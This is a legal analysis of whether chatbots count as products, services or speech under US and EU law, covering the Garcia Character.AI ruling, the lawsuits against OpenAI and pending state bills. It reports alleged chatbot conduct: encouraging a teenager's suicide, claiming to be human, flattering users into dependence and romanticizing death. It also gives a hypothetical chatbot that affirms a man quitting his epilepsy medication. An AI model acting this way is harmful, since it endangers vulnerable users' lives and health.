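Unlike a social media company, which mostly displays what its users write, a chatbot company supplies both the app and the words, although no employee chooses the words. To decide whether a chatbot is a product, American judges have turned to earlier cases about harmful maps, books and games, in which courts had to distinguish an object from the ideas it contained.

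### Maps, mushrooms and games

The usual starting point is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law whose rules state courts often adopt. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 402A of the second edition (1965) makes sellers strictly liable for defective products but doesn't define "product". Its examples are physical objects, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The third edition (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property.

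Software is hard to place under this definition because a company can mass-produce it, as SCOCAblog points out about social media apps, without handing over a physical object. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to the law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

The main exception for information is aeronautical charts. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The pilots' chart, made by Jeppesen, showed the approach from above and from the side in two pictures of the same size. They appeared to share a scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other 3. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart was a defective product. Four years later, in *Brocklesby v. United States*, it upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, which had turned a faulty government landing procedure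 into a chart and sold it.

The same court refused to extend this rule to a mushroom guide. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. The court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, because authors and publishers might otherwise be afraid to share ideas. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. The court also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

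This comparison is not very convincing, because someone deciding whether a mushroom is edible relies on a guide much as a pilot relies on a chart. A better distinction is between technical data that people apply almost mechanically and writing they must interpret. A chatbot can provide both in one conversation, for instance by converting a drug dose and then discussing whether life has meaning. The court in *Winter* also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

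Courts have treated games more like books. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued companies whose video games, film and websites had allegedly influenced the 14-year-old shooter. The Sixth Circuit ruled that a cassette or disc may be a product but the ideas it conveys are not. Another federal court dismissed product claims by a mother who blamed a video game for her son's stabbing. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world.

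An app can still be a product when the complaint is not about ideas. In a 2022 case, a Florida trial judge allowed a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver.

### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app Character.AI, in October 2024. Her lawyers describe the case as the first U.S. wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the suit in May 2025. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the following account was still unproven.

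Character.AI lets people exchange messages with chatbots called Characters, which imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. The Characters stuttered, wrote "uhm" and displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing. Many insisted they were real people when users asked. Until August 2024, the app's rating allowed children as young as 12 to use it.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He mostly talked to Characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told one of the Characters that he would come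 home to her, and the chatbot's reply encouraged him to. He died by suicide moments later.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design. She said the company did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed the Characters to behave like people.

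She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, this would turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about design, since every conversation depends on how the company built the app. The distinction between design and content works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot says, but badly for the human mannerisms. A company that gives its chatbot a stutter is making the same kind of choice as a novelist who gives one to a character, and nobody would call the novelist's choice a product defect.

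The ruling on speech was more tentative. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the Characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She relied partly on a 1976 Supreme Court case that let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't sell to. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that generates a chatbot's text.)

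The company had compared its Characters to characters in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that the company had to show how they were similar, because courts protect those media for expressing ideas. She cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage". She did not rule that it wasn't speech, and the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

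### Google as a possible parts supplier

Garcia also sued Google, where Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two engineers left to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with cloud computing and specialized chips. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

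Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. But under the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes harm, or if the maker substantially takes part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Conway held that similarity to technology Google had made public would not be enough. The claim could proceed because Garcia had also alleged that the app's model began at Google and that Google's computing services were essential to it. Her claim that Google had knowingly assisted the company's wrongdoing could also proceed, since Google's own researchers had warned about the risks of such models.

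This part of the ruling could matter to any company that supplies a model for another company's chatbot. A supplier that adapts its model to a customer's app is more exposed to liability than one that only rents out standard computing power, which has a good defense. Without the product classification, the component theory would not have applied, and Garcia would have had to show that Google itself was careless or knew what Character Technologies was doing wrong.

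Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the rest proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices. On negligence, she found that the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. Garcia could therefore have continued her suit against Character Technologies even if Conway had called the whole app a service.

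In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling immediately. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury tested Garcia's allegations and no appeals court examined Conway's reasoning. A trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers in later chatbot cases have relied heavily on this one. Companies that face many similar suits can often shape the law by settling the cases they might lose on appeal, but this settlement left an unfavorable opinion in place.

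### One accident under three labels

Suppose a man with epilepsy talks to a companion chatbot every night for two months. He writes that he feels cured. The chatbot agrees, praises his courage and never suggests asking a doctor. He stops taking his medication, has a seizure while driving and injures himself and a cyclist. One company runs the app, and another supplied the model and adapted it for the app. The company that runs the app had tested a safeguard that interrupts conversations about stopping prescribed medicine, but dropped it because people used the app less with the safeguard on.

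| | Product | Service | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the man must prove | A defect in the app caused his injury | The company owed him reasonable care, and its carelessness caused his injury | His claim doesn't penalize protected ideas, or the words fall within an exception |
| The company's main defenses | The harm came from ideas, not design; the design was reasonably safe; he misused the app | It owed no duty; it took reasonable care; he was careless himself | The First Amendment |
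| Who else he might sue | The model's supplier, as a component maker, and possibly sellers of the app | Anyone who was careless or knowingly helped | Usually only those responsible for the words |

Speech is mainly a defense that the company can raise against a product claim or a negligence claim, so it isn't a complete alternative to the product and service labels.

The legal difference between a product and a service is smaller than the term "strict liability" suggests. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $2 million in harm a year. Leaving it out would be negligent if the safeguard cost $1 million a year, but reasonable if it cost $3 million. The risk-benefit test that many courts apply to product designs would usually give the same answer.

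But classifying the chatbot as a product can still decide the case. Some states let a plaintiff win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a jury might find that here even if the safeguard cost $3 million. In California, a plaintiff who shows that a design caused the injury can also make the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, under the state Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. The man might then win without finding the company's records of the abandoned safeguard, which could be his best evidence in a negligence case.

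The cyclist benefits even more, because strict product liability in Florida has protected foreseeable bystanders since 1976. In a negligence case, the cyclist would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot company owes a duty to strangers on the road, and the company would argue that the driver chose to stop his medication.

How well the man's claim withstands a speech defense depends on how he describes the wrong. If he complains that the chatbot told him he was cured, the company can cite *Winter*, where a publisher was not liable for false information that had led to two liver transplants. If he complains that the company removed a working safeguard, his case is closer to *Garcia*. A skilled lawyer will choose the second description, since both refer to the same conversations.

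The man could also claim a manufacturing defect, which exists when one unit of a product departs from its intended design. If the company had trained the model always to recommend a doctor and it failed to do so in one conversation out of 10,000, he could argue that he had received the equivalent of a bad unit. The company would reply that every user got the same model. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) slides list manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings among the claims that would be available if chatbots were classed as products. The manufacturing-defect claim would come closest to true strict liability, because the company's care in training the model would be no defense.

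### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of chatbot cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve lawsuits from around California under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, or gave people information about harming themselves. OpenAI supported the coordination. The two plaintiffs who opposed it were Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The bank's case raises the bystander problem because the woman was not the person using ChatGPT.

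The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Garcia, filed seven of the twelve suits. They told the court that they wanted to apply traditional product liability to technology companies. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore chose the product label in these cases, much as importers chose the tobacco label for e-cigarettes.

In their petition, they blame ChatGPT's design features, alleging that the chatbot stored intimate details about its users, imitated human empathy, flattered them, kept conversations going and was available at any hour. Raine's complaint also relies on the consumer-expectation test, claiming that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

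OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a court accepted this description, the strict liability claims would fail. But the plaintiffs also allege negligence, and K.G.M. won her case against Meta and YouTube on negligence alone. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in predicting that the description would be "dispositive".

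By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A ruling by Schulman would not bind other trial judges. But the order names California's First Appellate District to review the cases, and a published decision from that court would bind trial judges statewide unless another appeals court disagreed.

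One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the boy's conversations with ChatGPT often returned to *eudaimonia*, a Greek philosophical term for flourishing. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. He also alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. The second allegation is stronger under *Garcia*'s reasoning, because philosophical discussion of death is among the chatbot outputs closest to protected ideas, whereas a crisis response is a feature OpenAI could build into ChatGPT whatever the subject.

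### Proving that a model has a defect

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs need to identify what is wrong with its design. Many states require them to show that the maker could have used a safer design. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses one word over another. National Law Review suggests that this could make the usual design-defect analysis a poor fit, since no engineer wrote an instruction that produced the harmful sentence.

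A plaintiff may not have to explain why a chatbot produced each word if a different version of the system would have behaved better. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made ChatGPT too flattering, and restored an earlier version. A company that can compare two versions and choose the less flattering one has shown that an alternative exists, even if it can't explain how either version works. The plaintiff would still have to show that the safer version would probably have prevented the injury, which could be difficult because the same prompt can produce different answers.

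Age checks, limits on long conversations and alerts to parents avoid most of this difficulty, because engineers add them deliberately and can test them separately. Courts have also found these features the easiest to distinguish from speech. Plaintiffs therefore have two reasons to focus on the app around the model, even when they think the model itself did most of the harm.

### The Florida State University suits

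OpenAI's most direct argument that ChatGPT is not a product came in Florida, where victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their relatives have sued the company in federal court. They allege that the gunman used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in one of the cases that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argued that a chatbot company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information.

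The older cases help OpenAI more here than they would help the defendants in *Garcia*. A third person committed the crime, as in *James v. Meow Media*, and accurate facts are harder to call a defect than a chatbot's claim to be human. The plaintiffs could respond by showing that ChatGPT did more than provide facts, for example that it gave further help after seeing signs of a planned attack. Unlike a book, ChatGPT can react to danger, and the complaint would be about how it did so.

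A widow has argued in court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in her case can follow Conway's opinion but doesn't have to.

### State suits that need no product label

State governments have found a way to sue OpenAI that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Florida sued in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23 under state consumer protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

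The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say OpenAI broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and they cite app ratings that allowed children as young as 12. They also claim that OpenAI wrongly presented ChatGPT as trustworthy. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide and violence and giving bad medical and tax advice. A second set of claims concerns the collection of children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

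Consumer protection laws generally cover the sale of both goods and services, so a state can win even if a court accepts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT. Claims about advertising also largely avoid the First Amendment defense. The Supreme Court has held since 1980 that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a company's statements about its safety record are its own speech, whether or not its chatbot's output is.

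As with the FDA's rules on medical claims, though, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer. States can partly avoid this problem by alleging unfair conduct as well as deception. They do something like this when they accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. But those allegations concern the chatbot's design and output, where OpenAI's speech arguments are stronger.

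The penalties in such cases usually go to the state, and an injured user still has to bring a private suit to recover full compensation. But the consumer laws let states proceed now, while the California courts are still deciding how to classify ChatGPT.

### Is the output speech?

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson make the best-known academic case for First Amendment protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They agree that a program has no constitutional rights of its own. They argue that its creators may have some, since creators influence what it writes, but they put more weight on users' rights to receive information and to use tools that help them write. The legal scholar Clay Calvert and the free-speech group FIRE also favor protection, and FIRE filed a brief supporting immediate review of Conway's ruling.

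The argument about users has a solid basis. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not those of the foreign governments that had sent the material. A reader can learn from a text, disagree with it or change her mind because of it, whether or not a person with constitutional rights wrote it.

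Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a language model produces text, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating. The company doesn't know what the model will write, and the user asks because she doesn't know the answer. On this view, regulating outputs means regulating how a machine behaves. Salib also worries that full protection would defeat laws meant to stop dangerous outputs, because courts strike down most laws that restrict speech based on its content.

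Salib is right that a chatbot's answer differs from an author's deliberate statement, but his conclusion that outputs are never speech goes too far. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor, most people would see an obvious free-speech violation, and users' right to receive information explains why. Salib's position would make such a law much harder to challenge.

This doesn't mean the First Amendment should block suits like Garcia's. The ban on criticism targets an idea, while a duty to check ages applies whatever the chatbot writes. A claim over romantic conversations with a 14-year-old is a harder case because it does depend on content, but even human speech loses protection in some circumstances. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and rejected her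 First Amendment defense. Minnesota's Supreme Court had been more protective of speech in 2014, when it struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it.

These cases involved people who had some idea of what they were doing. Several of the exceptions depend on the speaker's state of mind, which makes them hard for a plaintiff to rely on when a chatbot produced the words. Speech that incites a crime, for example, loses protection only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A chatbot may have no intention in the legal sense, and its maker usually doesn't know about the conversation. If courts gave outputs full protection and applied the exceptions unchanged, a company could have a stronger defense than a person who wrote the same words. Courts could avoid this result by asking what the company knew or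 should have known about the risk, as they do in negligence cases.

### Whose words are they?

A chatbot company may also invoke Section 230. The statute covers only information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot company trains the model that composes each answer, so it very likely has some part in creating the text. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the protection. Volokh reached the same conclusion that year in *Large Libel Models?*, although he favors First Amendment protection for AI output.

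A company could reply that its model learned everything from other people's writing. The *Brocklesby* court rejected a similar argument from Jeppesen, holding it liable for its chart even though the error came from the government. Section 230 is a different law, but the same reasoning applies because a chatbot also turns others' material into something new. The defense is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Conway didn't discuss Section 230 in her *Garcia* opinion.

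The two defenses also conflict. To use Section 230, a company has to argue that the words came from someone else, but to claim the First Amendment as a speaker, it has to argue that they express its own choices. For a company that wants to keep both defenses, the most useful speech argument is users' right to receive information, because that right doesn't depend on who the speaker is.

A Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, as Google's own statements and not as a display of other people's pages. This meant Google could be liable for their content, whereas in American debates a company usually calls output speech in order to escape liability. The difference lies mostly in the type of harm, because defamation law has always held speakers responsible for false claims about real people or businesses.

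American defamation law is harder on plaintiffs. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon realized the claim was false. The host also had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. Even if the court had treated the output as OpenAI's own statement, the host would still have needed to prove fault.

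## Bills and statutes that settle what a chatbot is

Judges classify chatbots one lawsuit at a time, and a case can settle before an appeals court rules, as *Garcia* did. A legislature can decide the question for everyone at once by declaring in a statute that a chatbot is a product, or it can regulate how companies run chatbots without classifying them. The European Union has instead rewritten its definition of "product" for all goods, including AI, that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

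### Declaring a chatbot a product

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced in February 2026 as HB 5044, would treat chatbots as "products for the purpose of strict liability". A provider would have to pay for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care.

HB 5044 does not mention a defect, which the plaintiff in an ordinary product case has to prove. Read literally, the bill might make a company pay someone who burned a hand while following a correct recipe from a chatbot. Judges would probably avoid that result by requiring a defect, which they could infer from the bill's reference to "other product liability actions". They would then have to decide what counts as a defect in a chatbot, which is already the hardest question in the cases before them.

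HB 5044 is also loose about who can sue. It gives that right to a "user", which it defines as "any natural person, regardless of age". The drafters were probably thinking of children, but the definition also covers people who never used the chatbot, such as the injured cyclist in the earlier example of the driver with epilepsy.

In Maryland, HB 1250 and its Senate counterpart, SB 827, put a similar clause near the end of a much longer set of rules. The bills (Maryland General Assembly, *Consumer Protection and Product Liability*, 2026) would have required a permanent on-screen warning that the chatbot isn't human, an hourly pop-up version of the warning, and monthly safety tests with published results. They would also have classified a chatbot as a product and required its developer and operator to ensure that it does not harm a user. Users could have sued over defects in design, manufacturing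 or marketing. This is closer to ordinary product law than the Illinois bill, though the duty to prevent all harm again has no stated limit. A user here is someone who deals with the chatbot directly, so the cyclist would have had to rely on existing law.

HB 1250 applied its warning and testing rules to state and local governments but exempted those governments from its product clause. The same chatbot would therefore have been a product under the bill if it belonged to a bank but not if it belonged to a city.

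The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the most carefully drafted of these bills. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It gives an injured person four ways to hold a developer liable. The person can show that the developer was careless in designing the system, was careless about instructions and warnings, or broke an express promise about the system. The fourth way is to show that the system was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous", which makes the developer liable even if it took all possible care.

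A bill that declares AI systems to be products would still require many plaintiffs to prove negligence. If they claim careless design, they must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't specify how strict liability would apply to design claims, so courts would have to decide whether a plaintiff can use a strict liability claim to avoid proving an alternative.

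The definition of "design" would help plaintiffs more than the label. It covers the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a company could not easily argue that no engineer designed the harmful reply.

Besides chatbots, the bill covers almost any software that makes recommendations or predictions, probably including route planners. It places less liability on companies that only use AI. A pharmacy that puts a licensed chatbot on its website would be a "deployer", liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the chatbot or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the pharmacy may be liable in its place. Neither the pharmacy nor the developer could use its terms of service to waive users' rights.

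Existing chatbots would get no exemption. The act would apply to every suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm occurred earlier. This is the reverse of grandfathering, and the kind of retroactive rule that Kaplow was willing to consider.

The sponsors also included a finding that the act sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech". But Congress can't change what the First Amendment protects by defining something as a product, so a company could raise the same speech defense under any of these bills as it does now.

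| Bill | What the plaintiff must prove | Whom it reaches | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Developers of most AI systems, and some deployers | Introduced September 2025 |
| Illinois HB 5044 | An injury from using the chatbot, and possibly a defect | Anyone who creates, distributes or offers a chatbot | Back to the Rules Committee, March 2026 |
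| Maryland HB 1250 and SB 827 | An injury to a user, and probably a defect | Developers and operators, except governments | Failed, April 2026 |
| Maryland HB 952, as amended | Same as HB 1250 | Operators and "developers", a term it leaves undefined | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |

Online trackers are unreliable on these outcomes. BillTracker's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) lists SB 827 as "Chaptered", which would mean it became law. But the *Sine Die Final Session Report* (2026) from the Maryland Tech Council, a trade group that lobbied on the bills, lists both versions among the bills that did not pass. The Illinois General Assembly's record shows that HB 5044 returned to the Rules Committee on March 27 without a vote, although legislators still heard testimony on it in May. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* shows no progress on the federal bill since its introduction.

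### The argument over the label

In *Testimony in Support of Maryland Chatbot Legislation*, Ben Winters (2026) of the Consumer Federation of America made the simplest case for these bills. If a dryer's faulty heat sensor causes a fire, the owner can sue. Winters argued that people hurt because a chatbot lacked a simple, foreseeable safeguard should also be able to sue, and that whether they can should not be "a litigation argument every time". He has a point about cost, since dozens of families are paying lawyers to argue in San Francisco over whether ChatGPT is a product, and the answer there won't bind courts in Maryland.

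The same groups promote the product label in legislatures and in court. HB 5044 is based on a model bill by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, as EPIC (2026) acknowledged when it testified for the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, which summarizes the sponsors' case, lists the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project among the endorsers. Those two groups are behind *Garcia* and several of the suits against OpenAI. The label would benefit both the lawyers who sue AI companies and their clients.

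Two technology trade groups argued that product law doesn't suit AI. NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that, unlike a brake pad, an AI system changes with each update and its effects depend on what the user types. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) called strict liability "unprecedented for software" and asked Maryland to hold companies liable only for knowing or intentional violations.

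Courts developed strict liability partly because some products injure people even when the maker is careful, and because the maker can spread the cost over all its customers. The difficulty of predicting a chatbot's output is therefore a weaker objection than it sounds. Frequent updates also help the company, because it can correct a chatbot overnight without the recall a carmaker needs to fix faulty brakes. CCIA's alternative would require plaintiffs to prove more than negligence does, since careless companies seldom break a rule knowingly.

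NetChoice also argued that Illinois's existing fraud and negligence laws are enough. They may be enough for some users, but OpenAI has argued in the Florida State University cases that it had no duty to warn anyone, so an injured person can't count on negligence law.

The trade groups make a stronger case about scope. NetChoice warned that HB 5044 could cover a page of search results or the spoken directions from a GPS. Spoken directions hardly simulate a conversation, but the bill has no exclusions, and an automated phone menu might well qualify. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) for HB 1250 lists retailers, insurers, film studios and video game makers as opponents alongside technology companies. Many of these businesses would only be using chatbots built by others, yet the bill would have made them strictly liable as operators.

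Jeremy Kudon, whose American Innovators Network represents about 30 start-ups, wrote that if Illinois departs from the California and New York models, compliance will become a puzzle "that only deep-pocketed corporations can solve" (Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). This is Peltzman's point about fixed costs, and it applies better to monthly safety tests than to liability, because a start-up with few users can injure few people, although one large judgment could still bankrupt it.

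Maryland's third bill, HB 952, gives some idea of how much the label itself matters to the industry. It began as a set of safety rules for companion chatbots, which the Maryland Tech Council generally supported. The council turned against the bill after the House broadened it and added the product clause. The House passed the amended bill 123 to 4, according to the Maryland General Assembly, but the Senate Finance Committee never voted on it.

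Something other than the product clause may have stopped the bill. EPIC supports the product label, but its testimony, *(Maryland) H.B. 952*, called the bill "unworkable" without major changes. It pointed out that the House used "developer", "operator" and "controller" almost interchangeably and defined only "operator". The product clause also refers to "a chatbot" in general, so it might have covered far more than the companion chatbots in the bill's title.

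### Rules for companion chatbots

Much of HB 952's original text came from California's SB 243, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots without classifying them as products, services or speech.

If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator also can't let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals.

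Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus attorney's fees. If an operator had no crisis protocol, the plaintiff could prove the violation without an expert on how language models work or a ruling on whether the chatbot is a product.

The drawback is that the law covers only the dangers legislators thought of. SB 243 has no rule about chatbots that encourage people to stop taking medication, so the man with epilepsy could not sue under it. He could still sue for negligence or defective design, because the law leaves other claims in place.

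New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Both let users sue and go further than California in restricting techniques that keep minors emotionally engaged.

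### Which chatbots are companions

California's law and Maryland's HB 952 use nearly the same words to define a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a general chatbot such as ChatGPT may qualify even when the company advertises it for office work.

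CCIA asked Maryland to cover only systems that companies design or market for companionship. That would give companies a clearer rule, but it would also let them avoid coverage by choosing their advertising carefully, as they can with the FDA's rules on medical devices.

Both definitions exclude customer-service bots, some video game characters and ordinary smart speakers. The Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2026), the amended text of HB 952, exempts a voice-activated speaker if it does not sustain a relationship across conversations and does not produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses".

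Suppose a widow uses a kitchen speaker to check the weather and set timers. The speaker is exempt. Then the manufacturer sends an update that lets it remember past conversations, and it starts asking her each morning how she slept and whether she still misses her husband. It has lost the exemption and very likely become a companion chatbot, although the hardware is the same. An e-bike can change category in a similar way when its owner unlocks a faster mode.

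A speaker that tells jokes but remembers nothing is harder to classify. The exemption may not apply, because jokes are supposed to produce an emotional response. But the speaker might not meet the main definition either, because it can't sustain a relationship. EPIC thought the wording was too vague to survive a court challenge, since even a forecast of sunshine makes some people happy and disappoints others.

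EPIC also warned that rules of conduct can violate the First Amendment. HB 952 would have restricted content "concerning" suicide when a user was at risk, which could include messages urging the person to stay alive. EPIC suggested covering only outputs that encourage suicide or affirm a decision to attempt it. This narrower wording is also better for users, because a company that fears liability for any mention of suicide might program its chatbot to change the subject.

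### Europe rewrites the definition of a product

The EU's first Product Liability Directive, from 1985, defined products as movable goods and electricity. For decades lawyers disagreed about whether that included software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, lists software in the definition. The preamble names AI systems and treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

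Information is still not a product under the directive, and the preamble gives the contents of e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had already drawn this line in 2021, in a case similar to the American one about the mushroom guide. An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for joint pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company could argue that the text is information, and the reader could reply that the AI system that produced it is a product. The directive has no rule for choosing between these arguments, so European courts will face a problem like the one in *Garcia*.

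Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges can consider its ability to keep learning after release. Individuals can recover for death and physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. They can't recover under the directive for damage to their reputation or purely financial loss, both of which the AI LEAD Act would cover.

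The rules on proof may help injured people more than the new definition does. Normally a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as one in the EU's AI Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

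In the epilepsy example, an American plaintiff might get the company's records of the abandoned safeguard through pretrial discovery, which is already broad. Many European countries have nothing comparable, so the disclosure rule is a larger change there than it would be in Illinois.

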